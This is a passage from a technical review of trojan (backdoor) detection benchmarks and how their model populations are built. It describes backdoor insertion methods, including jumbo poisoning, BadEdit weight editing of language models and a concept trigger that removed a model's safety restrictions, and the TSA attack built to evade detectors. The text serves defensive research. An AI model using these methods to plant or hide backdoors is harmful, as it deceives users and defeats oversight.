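| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

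Many-to-one trojans reduced the average margin in all three collections, while many-to-many trojans increased it on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. If a detector trained only on many-to-one CIFAR-10 models learned to treat a small margin as a sign of a trojan, it would tend to rate many-to-many models as less suspicious than clean ones, and so do worse than chance on them. These differences are small and are only averages, but they show that changing the mapping can reverse a clue as well as weaken it.

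Edraki and colleagues found that, whichever mapping a trojaned network used, the smallest changes needed to alter its answers for different images tended to point in similar directions. Their detector finds one shared direction, moves all the test images a little way along it and counts the errors. It correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models.

#### Universal Litmus Patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns* tested whether a detector could detect trojans whose triggers were absent from its training data. It created 20 small trigger patterns and randomly assigned ten to training the detector and ten to testing it. For traffic signs, it also used different pairs of source and target classes for training and testing. For example, if a test model was trojaned to misclassify class 3 as class 30, no trojaned model in the training half used that pair or the test model's trigger.

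Each traffic-sign population had 1,000 clean and 1,000 trojaned networks, split equally between training and testing. The detector's best AUC was 0.90 for one architecture and 0.96 for the other. It reached 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and about 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although for those two the creators separated only the triggers.

The detector had therefore not simply memorised ten patterns, but all the patterns in a given population were the same size. When the creators trained the detector on traffic-sign models with 7 × 7 triggers and tested it on models with 5 × 5 triggers, its AUC was 0.83. When they swapped the sizes, it was 0.80. With matching sizes, the same version of the detector, which used five optimised images, had scored 0.88 on one architecture and 0.96 on the other. Changing the trigger's width by two pixels apparently reduced the detector's performance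 more than using a new pattern of the familiar size.

#### Jumbo learning

Xu and colleagues dispensed with a fixed catalogue of triggers. For each trojaned shadow model, a program draws the settings at random. It changes a clean input $\mathbf{x}$ into a triggered input $\mathbf{x}'$ and replaces its label with the target $y_t$:

$$\mathbf{x}'=(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t}+\alpha\,\mathbf{x}\big),\qquad y'=y_t$$

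The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $\mathbf{t}$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. When $\alpha$ is 0, the pattern completely covers the image underneath. The program also samples $p$, the number of poisoned copies divided by the size of the original training set.

Take a digit classifier as an example. The defender has 2% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 1,200. A draw could go like this:

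| Setting | How the program draws it | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% chance of a small square, 20% chance of the whole image | small square |
| Size | 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels | 3 × 3 |
| Position | anywhere in the image | near the lower left |
| Pattern | random brightness from 0 to 1 for each pixel | includes one pixel of 0.9 |
| Transparency | for small squares, 25% chance of 0, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
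| Target label | any digit | 7 |
| Proportion $p$ | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose the pixel with pattern value 0.9 falls on an image pixel with brightness 0.1. The image pixel's new brightness is $(1-0.6)\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.1=0.42$. Pixels outside the square don't change.

The program picks 240 of the 1,200 images (20%), copies them, adds the trigger to each copy and labels the copies 7. About 24 of the originals will already show a 7. The program adds the copies to the original set, so the shadow model trains on 1,440 images with a poisoning rate of 16.7%. For a trigger that covers the whole image, the program instead draws a random transparency between 0.8 and 0.95, which leaves the digit visible under faint noise.

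Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 trojaned shadow models and 2,048 benign ones for each task. For each image task, on average, about 410 of the trojaned models have a trigger covering the whole image, 410 have an opaque square, and 1,230 have a partly transparent square.

### Does random sampling prepare a detector for new attacks?

Jumbo learning trains a classifier on many random triggers in the hope that it will learn what trojans have in common. This worked well within the method's own range of settings. The detector's AUC was 0.998 on MNIST models with opaque square triggers, even though Xu and colleagues made sure that no shadow model repeated the settings of a test model. The shadow models also covered only a small part of the range. A square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels can be placed in a 28 × 28 image in 2,606 ways, and the ten possible target labels bring this to 26,060 combinations.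 The roughly 1,640 shadow models with small squares could cover only about 6% of these, even before counting the different patterns.

They then tried triggers from outside that range, including an apple, a heart, a diagonal line and a watermark. Across five such shapes, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on MNIST and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. They also tested many-to-many mappings, although every trojaned shadow model had a single target label. The AUC for these mappings was at least 0.98 on the two image tasks and on electricity-meter data.

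Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) argued in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* that a meta-classifier is limited by the variety of triggers in its training set, and that covering every kind of trigger and model is almost impossible.

The results on new shapes answer this objection less well than they first seem to. Xu and colleagues stress that the new shapes change many pixels, whereas the patches in their training set change at most 25. But a fifth of their trojaned shadow models had triggers covering the whole image, so the detector had trained on triggers both smaller and larger than an apple-shaped one. The new triggers also had random pixel values, like those in training, so only their outlines were new.

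The many-to-many result is stronger because no shadow model had behaved that way. It suggests that the classifier had learned something more general than a bias towards one label, though this may not have been the trojan itself. In jumbo learning, the program adds poisoned copies to the training set, so trojaned models train on 5% to 50% more examples than benign ones. If the extra training leaves a trace, many-to-many models made the same way would have it too.

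A colour filter would be a harder test, because the jumbo formula generally cannot produce one. With the mask set to 1 everywhere, the formula shrinks each value by the same factor and adds a fixed amount. A sepia filter calculates a pixel's new red value from its old red, green and blue values together, so drawing more triggers from the formula would not produce one.

The closest evidence comes from Edraki and colleagues, who trained Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier on 80% of the CIFAR-10 models in Odysseus, with access to the networks' internals. It classified 92.5% of the remaining models correctly, but only 61.4% of models with colour filters as new triggers. The litmus-pattern detector's accuracy fell from an already low 68.6% on the familiar triggers to 62.9% on the new ones. Edraki and colleagues' own detector, which does not train on a large set of other models, dropped by only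 about two points, to 96.9%.

This supports Harikumar and colleagues, with some reservations. The filter test had only 12 trojaned models for each mapping, and it is hard to say how far 61.4% is from guessing without knowing the proportion of clean models. Edraki and colleagues were also comparing rival methods with their own. They trained the meta-classifier on models from Odysseus, not on jumbo draws, so the test shows that a learned detector can fail on an unfamiliar kind of trigger, but not that jumbo learning would have failed on this one.

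Xu and colleagues accept that their formula leaves out some trojans, and they propose adding new kinds as they appear. That is sensible, but somebody has to discover each new kind of attack first, so the objection largely stands.

Harikumar and colleagues' preferred method has a similar limit, but it comes from an assumption rather than a training set. They search for one patch that makes the network give nearly the same prediction for every image, then use entropy to measure how widely the predicted labels are spread. With ten classes and a trigger that works at least 99% of the time, the entropy is at most 0.11 bits. A clean network that correctly classifies equal numbers of images from all ten classes has an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the two are easy to tell apart. But a perfect many-to-many trigger would also give 3.32 bits, because it only exchanges the labels.

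Harikumar and colleagues report perfect detection on 50 clean and 50 trojaned models. They varied the size, transparency and position of the patches, but within each dataset every trojan had the same target label, "stop sign" for traffic signs and "horse" for CIFAR-10. The test therefore included no trojans with several target labels, which are the most likely to defeat the method because it assumes only one. Neural Cleanse makes the same assumption, and it scored AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.52 when Xu and colleagues ran it on many-to-many trojans in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

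More random draws are useful up to a point because they stop a detector from memorising particular triggers, but they don't add new kinds of trigger or mapping. To test a detector on kinds it hasn't seen, the evaluator can leave a whole kind out of the training set, for example by training on patches alone and testing on filters, or by keeping every many-to-many model for the test.

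## How do architecture and insertion method change the population?

Two trojaned networks can have the same trigger and target label but differ in almost every weight. The evaluator also chooses the architecture, the starting weights and how to insert the trojan, and these choices affect which detectors do well on the population.

An evaluator can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tune it by continuing to train an already trained network. Poisoned data will insert a trojan either way. The TrojAI team says it trained from scratch whenever it could, to get the variety in weights that random starts produce.

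### Hidden units have no fixed order

Part of the difference between such models is only a matter of order. A network's middle layers consist of hidden units, each of which computes a number and passes it on. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+3x_2),\qquad y=4h_1-h_2$$

Network B in the table below has the same two hidden units as network A, but in the opposite order. Every weight in B differs from the weight in the same place in A, yet the two networks compute the same function.

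| | Network A | Network B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into hidden unit 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1 |
| Weights into hidden unit 2 | 1, 3 | 2, −1 | 1.5, 1 |
| Weights from the hidden units to the output | 4, −1 | −1, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Output for the input (3, 1) | 14 | 14 | 16.5 |
| Output for the input (1, 3) | −10 | −10 | 13.5 |

The same swap works in larger layers. Let $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the weights and biases that feed a layer of hidden units, let $W_{\ell+1}$ be the weights that lead out of it, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. The new weights

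$$W'_\ell=PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell=Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

give the same output as the old ones for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings for a ResNet-50 at about $10^{55{,}109}$. The observable universe has roughly $10^{82}$ atoms.

In a model trained from scratch, the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples determine which unit learns which function. The 5,000th weight of one such model therefore usually doesn't correspond to the 5,000th weight of another, and a classifier that compares models position by position picks up mostly noise.

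The last column of the table shows that the network halfway between A and B gets both answers wrong. This is why researchers often describe separately trained networks as lying in different "basins", regions of weight space where the error is low. Averaging the weights of two real networks usually also increases the error. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes avoiding this by merging networks in pairs, aligning their units before each merge.

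Ainsworth and colleagues argue that differences in unit order account for much of the apparent distance between basins. They wrote three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. After they matched two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, the error did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the rise in error but did not eliminate it.

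A detector could use the same trick to put scratch-trained models into a common order. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried aligning the models first, but this didn't reliably beat the much cruder method of sorting the weights in each block by value. In the example, sorting turns the hidden-layer weights of both A and B into −1, 1, 2, 3. Sorting also loses information. A network with weights 2 and 3 into one hidden unit and 1 and −1 into the other has the same sorted list, but with A's output weights it gives 34 for the input (3, 1), not 14.

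For models trained from scratch, the benefits of sorting units mostly outweighed the drawbacks. On digit classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On fine-tuned ResNets from a TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because fine-tuned models keep the unit order of their source model and sorting destroys it.

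Simple summary statistics, such as the largest weight in a layer, do not depend on the order of the units. This also helps against an attacker, who could fine-tune a trojan into a public model and then shuffle its hidden units without changing its behaviour.

### Models tuned from one source

When every model in a population starts from the same network, a detector can subtract that network's weights to isolate the changes from training. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the source network, 0.502 in a clean fine-tuned model and 0.507 in a trojaned one. The two final weights differ by only 1%, but the change from the source is 3.5 times as large in the trojaned model.

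Huster and colleagues point out that subtraction alone does not make the two groups easier to separate with a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. It helps when combined with normalisation, which divides each block of weights by its standard deviation. Subtracting the source's weights first means this division puts the changes on a common scale, whereas the standard deviation would otherwise mostly reflect the source's weights.

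The TrojAI team found that weight analysis detected trojans much more easily in fine-tuned populations, because the models had drifted so little from their source. The team also reports that trigger inversion worked better on scratch-trained models, and attributes this to those models having no common reference to compare against. That explains why weight analysis gets worse, but not why trigger inversion would get better. Trigger inversion should not be affected by unit order, because it works from a network's responses to inputs. The rounds also differed in task, architecture and trigger, so they don't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

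Training some kinds of model from scratch was too expensive, so the team used public pre-trained networks in its object-detection rounds and fine-tuned all of its large language models. Huster and colleagues, whose work IARPA funded, describe TrojAI's vision and language models in general as fine-tuned, with only the reinforcement-learning agents starting from random weights. Both accounts can be right if vision models were trained from scratch mostly in the early rounds, since Huster and colleagues tested their method on rounds from 2022 and 2023. Anyone reusing a TrojAI set should check the starting weights for each round.

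Which kind of population is more realistic depends on the attacker. In TrojAI's scenario, an attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A user of that model may be able to get the original and subtract its weights. In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, an outside trainer may build the network from scratch, so there may be no original to subtract.

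When a population is built by fine-tuning a source model, the evaluator has to fine-tune the clean models too, on comparable data and for a comparable time. If the clean models were untouched copies of the source, subtracting the source's weights would give exactly zero for every clean model, and a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the weights had changed.

### Mixing architectures

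A weight in a ResNet has no counterpart in a network with different layers. Huster and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier for each architecture, and they count two networks as having the same architecture only if their layers match in type, arrangement and size. (They make an exception for the few blocks whose size depends on the number of classes, and simply leave those out.)

When weight analysis uses a separate classifier for each combination of task and architecture, a mixed population leaves few models to train each one. A TrojAI round from January 2022 had 210 training models, but they covered three language tasks and three architectures, which left about 23 models for each of the nine classifiers. The method generally needs about 50. Trigger inversion avoids this problem because it searches each network separately. A wide mix of architectures therefore makes a population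 better for testing whether a detector is general, but worse for training weight analysis.

One way round this is to describe every network in the same terms, whatever its architecture. The team at SRI International, one of TrojAI's contractors, fed a classifier histograms of the weights in each layer and designed it to ignore the order of the layers, hoping it would generalise to architectures that were not in its training data. It often scored below the leaders, and the team suspected that histograms leave out too much information.

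Whatever mix of architectures a population contains, architecture must not predict whether a model is trojaned. Suppose a population has 50 clean models, of which 40 are ResNets and 10 are VGG networks, and 50 trojaned models, of which 10 are ResNets and 40 are VGG networks. A detector that checks only the architecture and flags every VGG network is right 80% of the time and has an AUC of 0.80.

Accuracy thresholds can unbalance a set in this way even if the evaluator planned a balanced one, for example if VGG networks fail to learn the trojan more often than ResNets. The evaluator then has to train replacements of the same architecture and status, as with the moving triggers in Karra and colleagues' experiment.

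### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also insert a trojan into a language model with hardly any training, by calculating new values for a few of its weights. The technique grew out of methods for correcting a model's factual errors, such as Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, corrupted parts of the input, measured the effect on the output, and concluded that factual associations depend mainly on small two-layer networks in the model's middle layers. They treat each of these networks as a lookup table. The first layer turns a phrase such as "the CEO of Apple" into a list of numbers, the key $k$. The second layer multiplies the key by a matrix $W$ to get a value $v=Wk$, which makes the model more likely to output a particular name.

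To change the fact, the editor runs several texts containing the phrase through the model to find the key, then searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model produce the new answer. It remains to change the matrix so that it returns $v^*$ for that key. The simplest way is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v^*$, as required. Multiplying it by a key at right angles to $k$ gives the same result as before the edit, because the added term is zero. Real keys overlap, so practical methods also estimate which directions ordinary text uses most and keep the change away from them.

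*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack. It starts with 15 ordinary examples of a task, copies each with a rare string such as "cf" inserted at a random place, and gives the copies the attacker's label. The trigger's internal representation changes with the surrounding text, so the method calculates a separate key and value for each copy. It does the same for the 15 clean examples to protect normal performance, then applies the edits in small batches to a few neighbouring layers.

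An edit takes about 120 seconds, with an attack success rate often close to 100% and little loss of ordinary performance. For comparison, Li and colleagues inserted a trojan into GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, by ordinary poisoned fine-tuning on film reviews:

| Reviews available | Attack success rate | Drop in score on an unrelated question-answering task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
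| 67,349 | 99.37% | 29.00% | 2.2 hours |
| 1,500 | 97.37% | 26.31% | 0.5 hours |
| 150 | 89.49% | 27.06% | 0.2 hours |
| 15 | 73.65% | 24.94% | 200 seconds |

The drop on the unrelated task may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the trojan. Li and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to forget old skills when it trains on something new, and a clean model fine-tuned on the same reviews would presumably forget them too. A detector that treats the drop as a sign of poisoned fine-tuning could therefore flag clean models, and an edited model would not show the drop.

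Edited models also lack other traces of poisoned training. They have no long training run on triggered examples, and most of their weights are identical to the source model's. But anyone who has the source model could detect the edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The difference would be zero except in a few matrices, where it would have unusually low rank. With 15 triggered and 15 clean examples, the rank is at most 30, compared with a maximum of 1,600 for a matrix of this kind in GPT-2-XL. Fine-tuning by a later owner would obscure this pattern, and Li and colleagues report that the trojan survives such fine-tuning.

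Editing appeals to evaluators because it is fast. At 120 seconds each, 500 edited models would take about 17 hours, compared with more than ten days for 500 models fine-tuned on 1,500 reviews each. The clean half of an edited set would need harmless edits of a similar size, for the same reason that the clean half of a fine-tuned set needs fine-tuning.

Editing also permits triggers that are hard to create by stamping a fixed pattern on training data. Grimes and colleagues inserted trojans that respond to a concept, such as computer science, rather than particular words. In one case, the trojan made the model drop its safety restrictions. These trojans have no fixed trigger phrase for a detector to find.

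TrojAI left out one other method, in which the attacker changes the architecture itself, for example by adding a branch that detects the trigger. The team reasoned that a buyer can catch this by reading the network's definition, since most networks follow well-known published designs and any departure would need explaining. That seems right for a standard ResNet, but the reasoning is weaker for a custom design, because the buyer has no published version to compare it with.

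### What makes a backdoor detectable

Some recipes produce trojans that are harder to find by any method. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, tried to capture this in a single quantity. The team, from Indiana University, compares the task a clean model learns with the task a trojaned model learns, and treats each as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs $x$ and answers $y$. The backdoor distance between the clean distribution $D_P$ and the trojaned distribution $D_B$ is

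$$d(D_P,D_B)=\sup_{h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{D_P}h(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{D_B}h(x,y)\Big]$$

where $h$ can be any function with values from 0 to 1. In other words, it is the largest gap in average score that any such function can open between the two tasks. A distance of 0 means that the tasks are identical, and 1 means that they have nothing in common.

Four factors control the distance:

| Factor | Meaning | What increases it |
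|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | how often the trojaned model's task includes triggered inputs, relative to how common their originals are in normal use | more poisoning |
| $\kappa$ | how much more common the originals are than their triggered versions in normal use | a stranger trigger |
| $S$ | how differently the clean and trojaned models answer triggered inputs | a more confident wrong answer |
| $\Pr(B)$ | the share of normal inputs on which the trigger would work | attacking more classes, or a trigger that still works when slightly altered |

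For $\kappa\ge 1$ and $\beta$ between $1/\kappa$ and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-S}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(B)\ \le\ d\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

where $Z$ is a scaling term close to 1 if the attack affects few inputs. A strange trigger has a large $\kappa$, so the second term on the left almost disappears and the distance is close to $\beta\Pr(B)$ whatever the model's answers look like. To hide a trojan without poisoning less, the attacker therefore has to make the triggered inputs look ordinary and the answers less extreme at the same time.

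Cutting the poisoning rate $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 reduced the success rate of a BadNets-style attack from 99.97% to 38.85%.

In a later version for TrojAI, the Indiana team accounted for imperfect training. A real trojaned model also changes its answers to some inputs without a trigger, and these side effects add to the distance.

Tang and colleagues designed an attack, TSA, to keep the distance small. It alters each image slightly, moves it close to the point where a clean model would change its prediction, and trains the trojaned model to score the target label only slightly above the others. To compare TSA with five existing attacks, they trained 800 clean and 4,800 trojaned models on four image datasets and ran six detectors on them. They drew every model's architecture at random from the same four, so architecture could give very little information about whether a model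 was trojaned.

They define detectability as $2\,|\text{accuracy}-0.5|$ for the best of the six detectors, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The CIFAR-10 results, with the distance divided by $\beta\Pr(B)$, were:

| Attack | Distance | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SIG (a faint wave pattern, with correct labels) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CB (a mixture of two ordinary images) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
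| IAB (a different trigger for each image) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| WB (triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TSA | 0.37 | 0.27 |

All six detectors classified at least 98% of the models correctly when the trojans were BadNets patches. With TSA trojans, their accuracy was between 49% and 63%. Across all four image collections, the correlation between distance and detectability was 0.98.

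That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the 24 results fall into three groups. Sixteen are near 1, four are around 0.65 to 0.7, and the four for TSA are much lower. A second experiment filled the gaps between these groups by making TSA trojans on CIFAR-10 at nine different target distances. Two detectors found the trojans more easily as the distance grew, again with a correlation of 0.98.

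The estimates also do not quite fit the theory. For TSA on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at about 21.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lower bound implies that the distance in their table should be at least about 0.53, even if $S$ is zero, but it is 0.37. WB has the same problem. They acknowledge that their distance estimates are imprecise, and their approximation of $\kappa$ may also be off. The ranking of the attacks seems more trustworthy than the exact values.

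They also derive a lower bound on the distance between a trojaned model's weights and a clean model's, and this bound grows with the backdoor distance. The derivation treats the trojaned model as a clean model that has been trained further, so it suits a fine-tuned population. In a population trained from scratch, two clean models can be much further apart than this bound because their hidden units are ordered differently.

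## When does a model count as clean or trojaned?

Training on poisoned data does not always produce a working trojan, and training on clean data sometimes produces a weakness that closely resembles one. Evaluators therefore have to decide which trained networks to keep and how to label them, and they have used different criteria.

### Acceptance rules

Requiring a minimum performance on ordinary inputs excludes badly trained networks, which Reese and colleagues warn can be hard to tell from trojaned ones. Requiring a minimum performance on triggered inputs excludes models that never properly learned the trojan.

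| Population | Minimum on ordinary inputs | Minimum on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI image rounds of June, August and December 2020 | accuracy above 99% | none stated |
| TrojAI review round, March 2021 | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
| TrojAI question answering, August 2023 | F1 above 0.75 | F1 above 0.75 |
| TrojAI language models, April 2024 | MMLU above 0.38 | ASR above 0.95 for every trigger |
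| Odysseus | close to a clean model's accuracy, for example within 2% | none stated |

F1 measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with the words in the desired answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For triggered questions, the desired answer is the one the attacker wants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25, so 0.38 is not a demanding standard.

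The early image rounds have no written minimum accuracy on triggered images, although Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's triggers almost always worked. In the third of these rounds, documented in NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, each trojaned model's folder includes its accuracy on triggered example images, so researchers can apply their own minimum afterwards.

The review round's fixed minimum would pass both a clean model with 92% accuracy and a trojaned one with 81%. The relative minimum that Edraki and colleagues used for Odysseus would reject the trojaned model, which leaves a smaller accuracy gap that a detector could use as a shortcut. However, a relative minimum requires comparable clean models to measure against.

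If a rule requires every trigger in a model to pass, models with several triggers are the most likely to be left out of the finished set. For example, if each trigger has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, a model with one trigger passes 80% of the time, but a model with three passes only 51% of the time.

The evaluator knows a trojaned model's trigger, so these checks can confirm that the trojan works by counting how often the trigger succeeds. A clean model has no known trigger to test, so the checks cannot confirm that it is clean, and its label depends on the record of how it was made.

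That record can be wrong, as it was when a packaging error gave triggers to supposedly clean review models. It can also be incomplete. Reese and colleagues point out that someone else may already have poisoned data taken from the web, and an evaluator who fine-tunes a public language model usually knows little about its original training. In practice, therefore, "clean" means that the evaluator didn't insert a trojan.

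### The leftover models

Reese and colleagues count 28,235 models that TrojAI trained for ten rounds but didn't use, about three times as many as it released in those rounds.

| Round | Models released | Models left over |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, March 2021 | 2,664 | 15,464 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 360 | 5,469 |
| Reviews, April 2021 | 1,008 | 2,106 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,583 | 1,835 |
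| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 1,119 |
| Five other rounds | 3,142 | 2,242 |
| **Total** | **9,243** | **28,235** |

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), which makes these models public, explains that some were surplus and others missed the minimum for accuracy or ASR. It warns that the models may be poorly trained and advises users to check each one's records. It doesn't say how many models are in each group, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the table. The collection is also incomplete. The team trained 209 models for the April 2024 language-model round and released 24, but the count includes none of the other 185.

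Rejecting models can change a detector's measured detection rate, because the rejected models probably differ from the accepted ones in more than quality. Suppose an evaluator trains 200 trojaned models, 120 with strong trojans (a high attack success rate) and 80 with weak ones. A detector that catches 90% of the strong trojans and 50% of the weak ones has a detection rate of 74% on all 200 models. If the evaluator discards the models with weak trojans, the measured rate is 90%.

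A minimum ASR can also favour one kind of trojan over another. Reese and colleagues describe a study of 40 of the 209 language models, including some that the round had left out. Each trojan made the model produce a fixed phrase when a trigger appeared. Training put the phrase immediately after the trigger in some cases and at a random point later in the text in others. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to a network's internal state, to recognise when a trojan was active.

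The best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.998 when the phrase came immediately and 0.865 when it came later. These probes classify inputs, not whole models, so the figures don't directly measure model-level detection. Across all the trojans, AUC correlated with ASR (about 0.8) and even more strongly with whether the phrase came immediately (above 0.9). Correlations that strong are possible only if trojans with immediate phrases also had a higher average ASR. A minimum ASR of 0.95 would therefore tend to keep the trojans on which the probes did best.

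Within each of the two kinds of trojan, ASR predicted AUC much less well, with a correlation of 0.48 for immediate phrases and −0.20 for later ones. In this case, the bias seems to come mainly from which kinds of trojan pass the test.

### Trojans that work only sometimes

An attacker who gets only one chance needs a trigger that works nearly every time, but one who can try repeatedly can use a less reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues add that a trojan with a low attack success rate needs fewer poisoned examples and may be less conspicuous.

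The TrojAI team used models it had trained but not released to test whether existing detectors could still catch such trojans. The first test used the question-answering round of August 2023. The team kept the minimum F1 of 0.75 on ordinary questions but selected trojaned models that scored below 0.75 on triggered questions. Most of these models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6.

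The team then measured how well every detector submitted by March 2024 separated these models from the clean ones in the original test set. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that had done well on the original trojans did not drop noticeably more than the others, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans.

For this round, the minimum ASR seems to have caused little bias. The result is slightly odd, because a detector that looks for a working trigger should have trouble when the trigger seldom works. Perhaps poisoned training changes a network well before the trigger becomes reliable. The detectors may also have responded to some other effect of how the team made its trojaned models, one that weak and strong trojans would share. The weak set also included slightly more models with low scores on ordinary questions, which may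 have made its models easier to detect. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The second test, on the April 2024 language models, had very different results. The team selected 12 of 40 models with an MMLU score above 0.38 and an ASR below 0.95 for every trigger, then ran each competing team's best detector on them. The top four detectors had scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the round's test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

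The small test sets weaken the evidence that a minimum ASR can make a detector look better than it is. If six of the 12 models in the original test set were clean, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on those six and the 12 weaker trojans. Choosing each team's best submission also favours detectors that scored well on the original models by chance. The two rounds also differed in task and model size, so it isn't clear why one group of detectors could handle the weaker trojans and the other couldn't.

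### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a network picks up from ordinary training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies sites in aerial photographs. Schools in the training images often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the network learns to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. Someone could then disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

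The same could happen with the traffic signs described earlier. If a city had put square yellow inventory stickers on its speed-limit signs before anyone photographed them, a network trained on unaltered photographs might learn that yellow squares mean "speed limit". The table compares this with other ways a network can misclassify a stop sign.

| Case | What goes wrong | Where the weakness comes from |
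|---|---|---|
| Trojan | a yellow square turns stop signs into speed-limit signs | an attacker poisoned the training data |
| Natural trojan | a yellow square turns stop signs into speed-limit signs | speed-limit signs in honest data happened to have yellow stickers |
| Adversarial example | a specially calculated change makes the network misread a stop sign | someone searched the finished network for a change that fools it |
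| Plain misclassification | the network misreads a blurred stop sign with nothing added | the network isn't accurate enough |

The boundary between adversarial examples and trojans is blurry. Some adversarial changes work on many images, so they act much like triggers, and attackers can plant an adversarial pattern as the trigger of a trojan. The TrojAI team tried to keep the two categories apart by training accurate networks that resisted adversarial examples.

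#### Clean models that many detectors flagged

Researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory studied the false alarms in the first 12 TrojAI rounds. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent. They found that the best detectors from at least half of the teams misclassified 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

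The researchers then compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training. In the March 2021 review round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 used. These patterns are only leads, because the researchers flagged any setting that looked more unusual than in 95% of the random groups, which will happen to about one setting in 20 by chance. Many models with the same settings were also judged correctly.

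A simpler explanation for some of the 36 "false alarms" may be that the detectors ran on models that did contain triggers. According to the catalogue entry for that round's 504 test models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge nlp sentiment classification mar2021 test*, the packaging error had put triggers into some of the nominally clean ones. The analysis counted 252 clean models, half of 504, so it apparently did not exclude the contaminated ones.

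#### Searching clean models for triggers

The laboratory also looked for trigger-like patches directly, using traffic-sign networks from the September 2022 round. For each network, the researchers optimised a patch to produce the same wrong answer on many images. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5–15% of a sign's area, to match TrojAI's triggers. Others covered as much as 75% of the sign or sat in a corner of the picture. The researchers ran each attack from five random starting points.

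Large patches often fooled clean and trojaned networks alike, as one would expect when a patch covers most of a sign. With small patches on the sign, only trojaned networks had a long tail of high success rates. In many of those cases, the program had found the planted trojan. Among the patches with a success rate above 80% that attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the trojan's target class. After the researchers removed all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned networks gave similar results.

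They also tried patches of plain black, random noise and unfamiliar signs. These worked less well than the optimised patches, so just sticking something on a sign was usually not enough.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are much weaker than planted triggers. They report that small patches unrelated to a trojan reach at most 80%, compared with nearly 100% for TrojAI's triggers. They therefore argue that the clean and trojaned labels were sound and that natural vulnerabilities do not appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

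The difference in strength is reasonably well supported, but the 80% ceiling is doubtful. In the same account, some patches on classes with no planted trigger were also above 80%, and only 18% of those led to a trojan's target. The rest seem to be strong patches unrelated to a trojan, at least on trojaned networks.

The claim about scores is weaker. In the September 2022 round, only one of the 108 clean test models was misjudged by at least half of the teams. That is too few shared false alarms to show whether natural vulnerabilities cause them. The December 2020 image round would have been a better choice because it had 11 such models out of 144.

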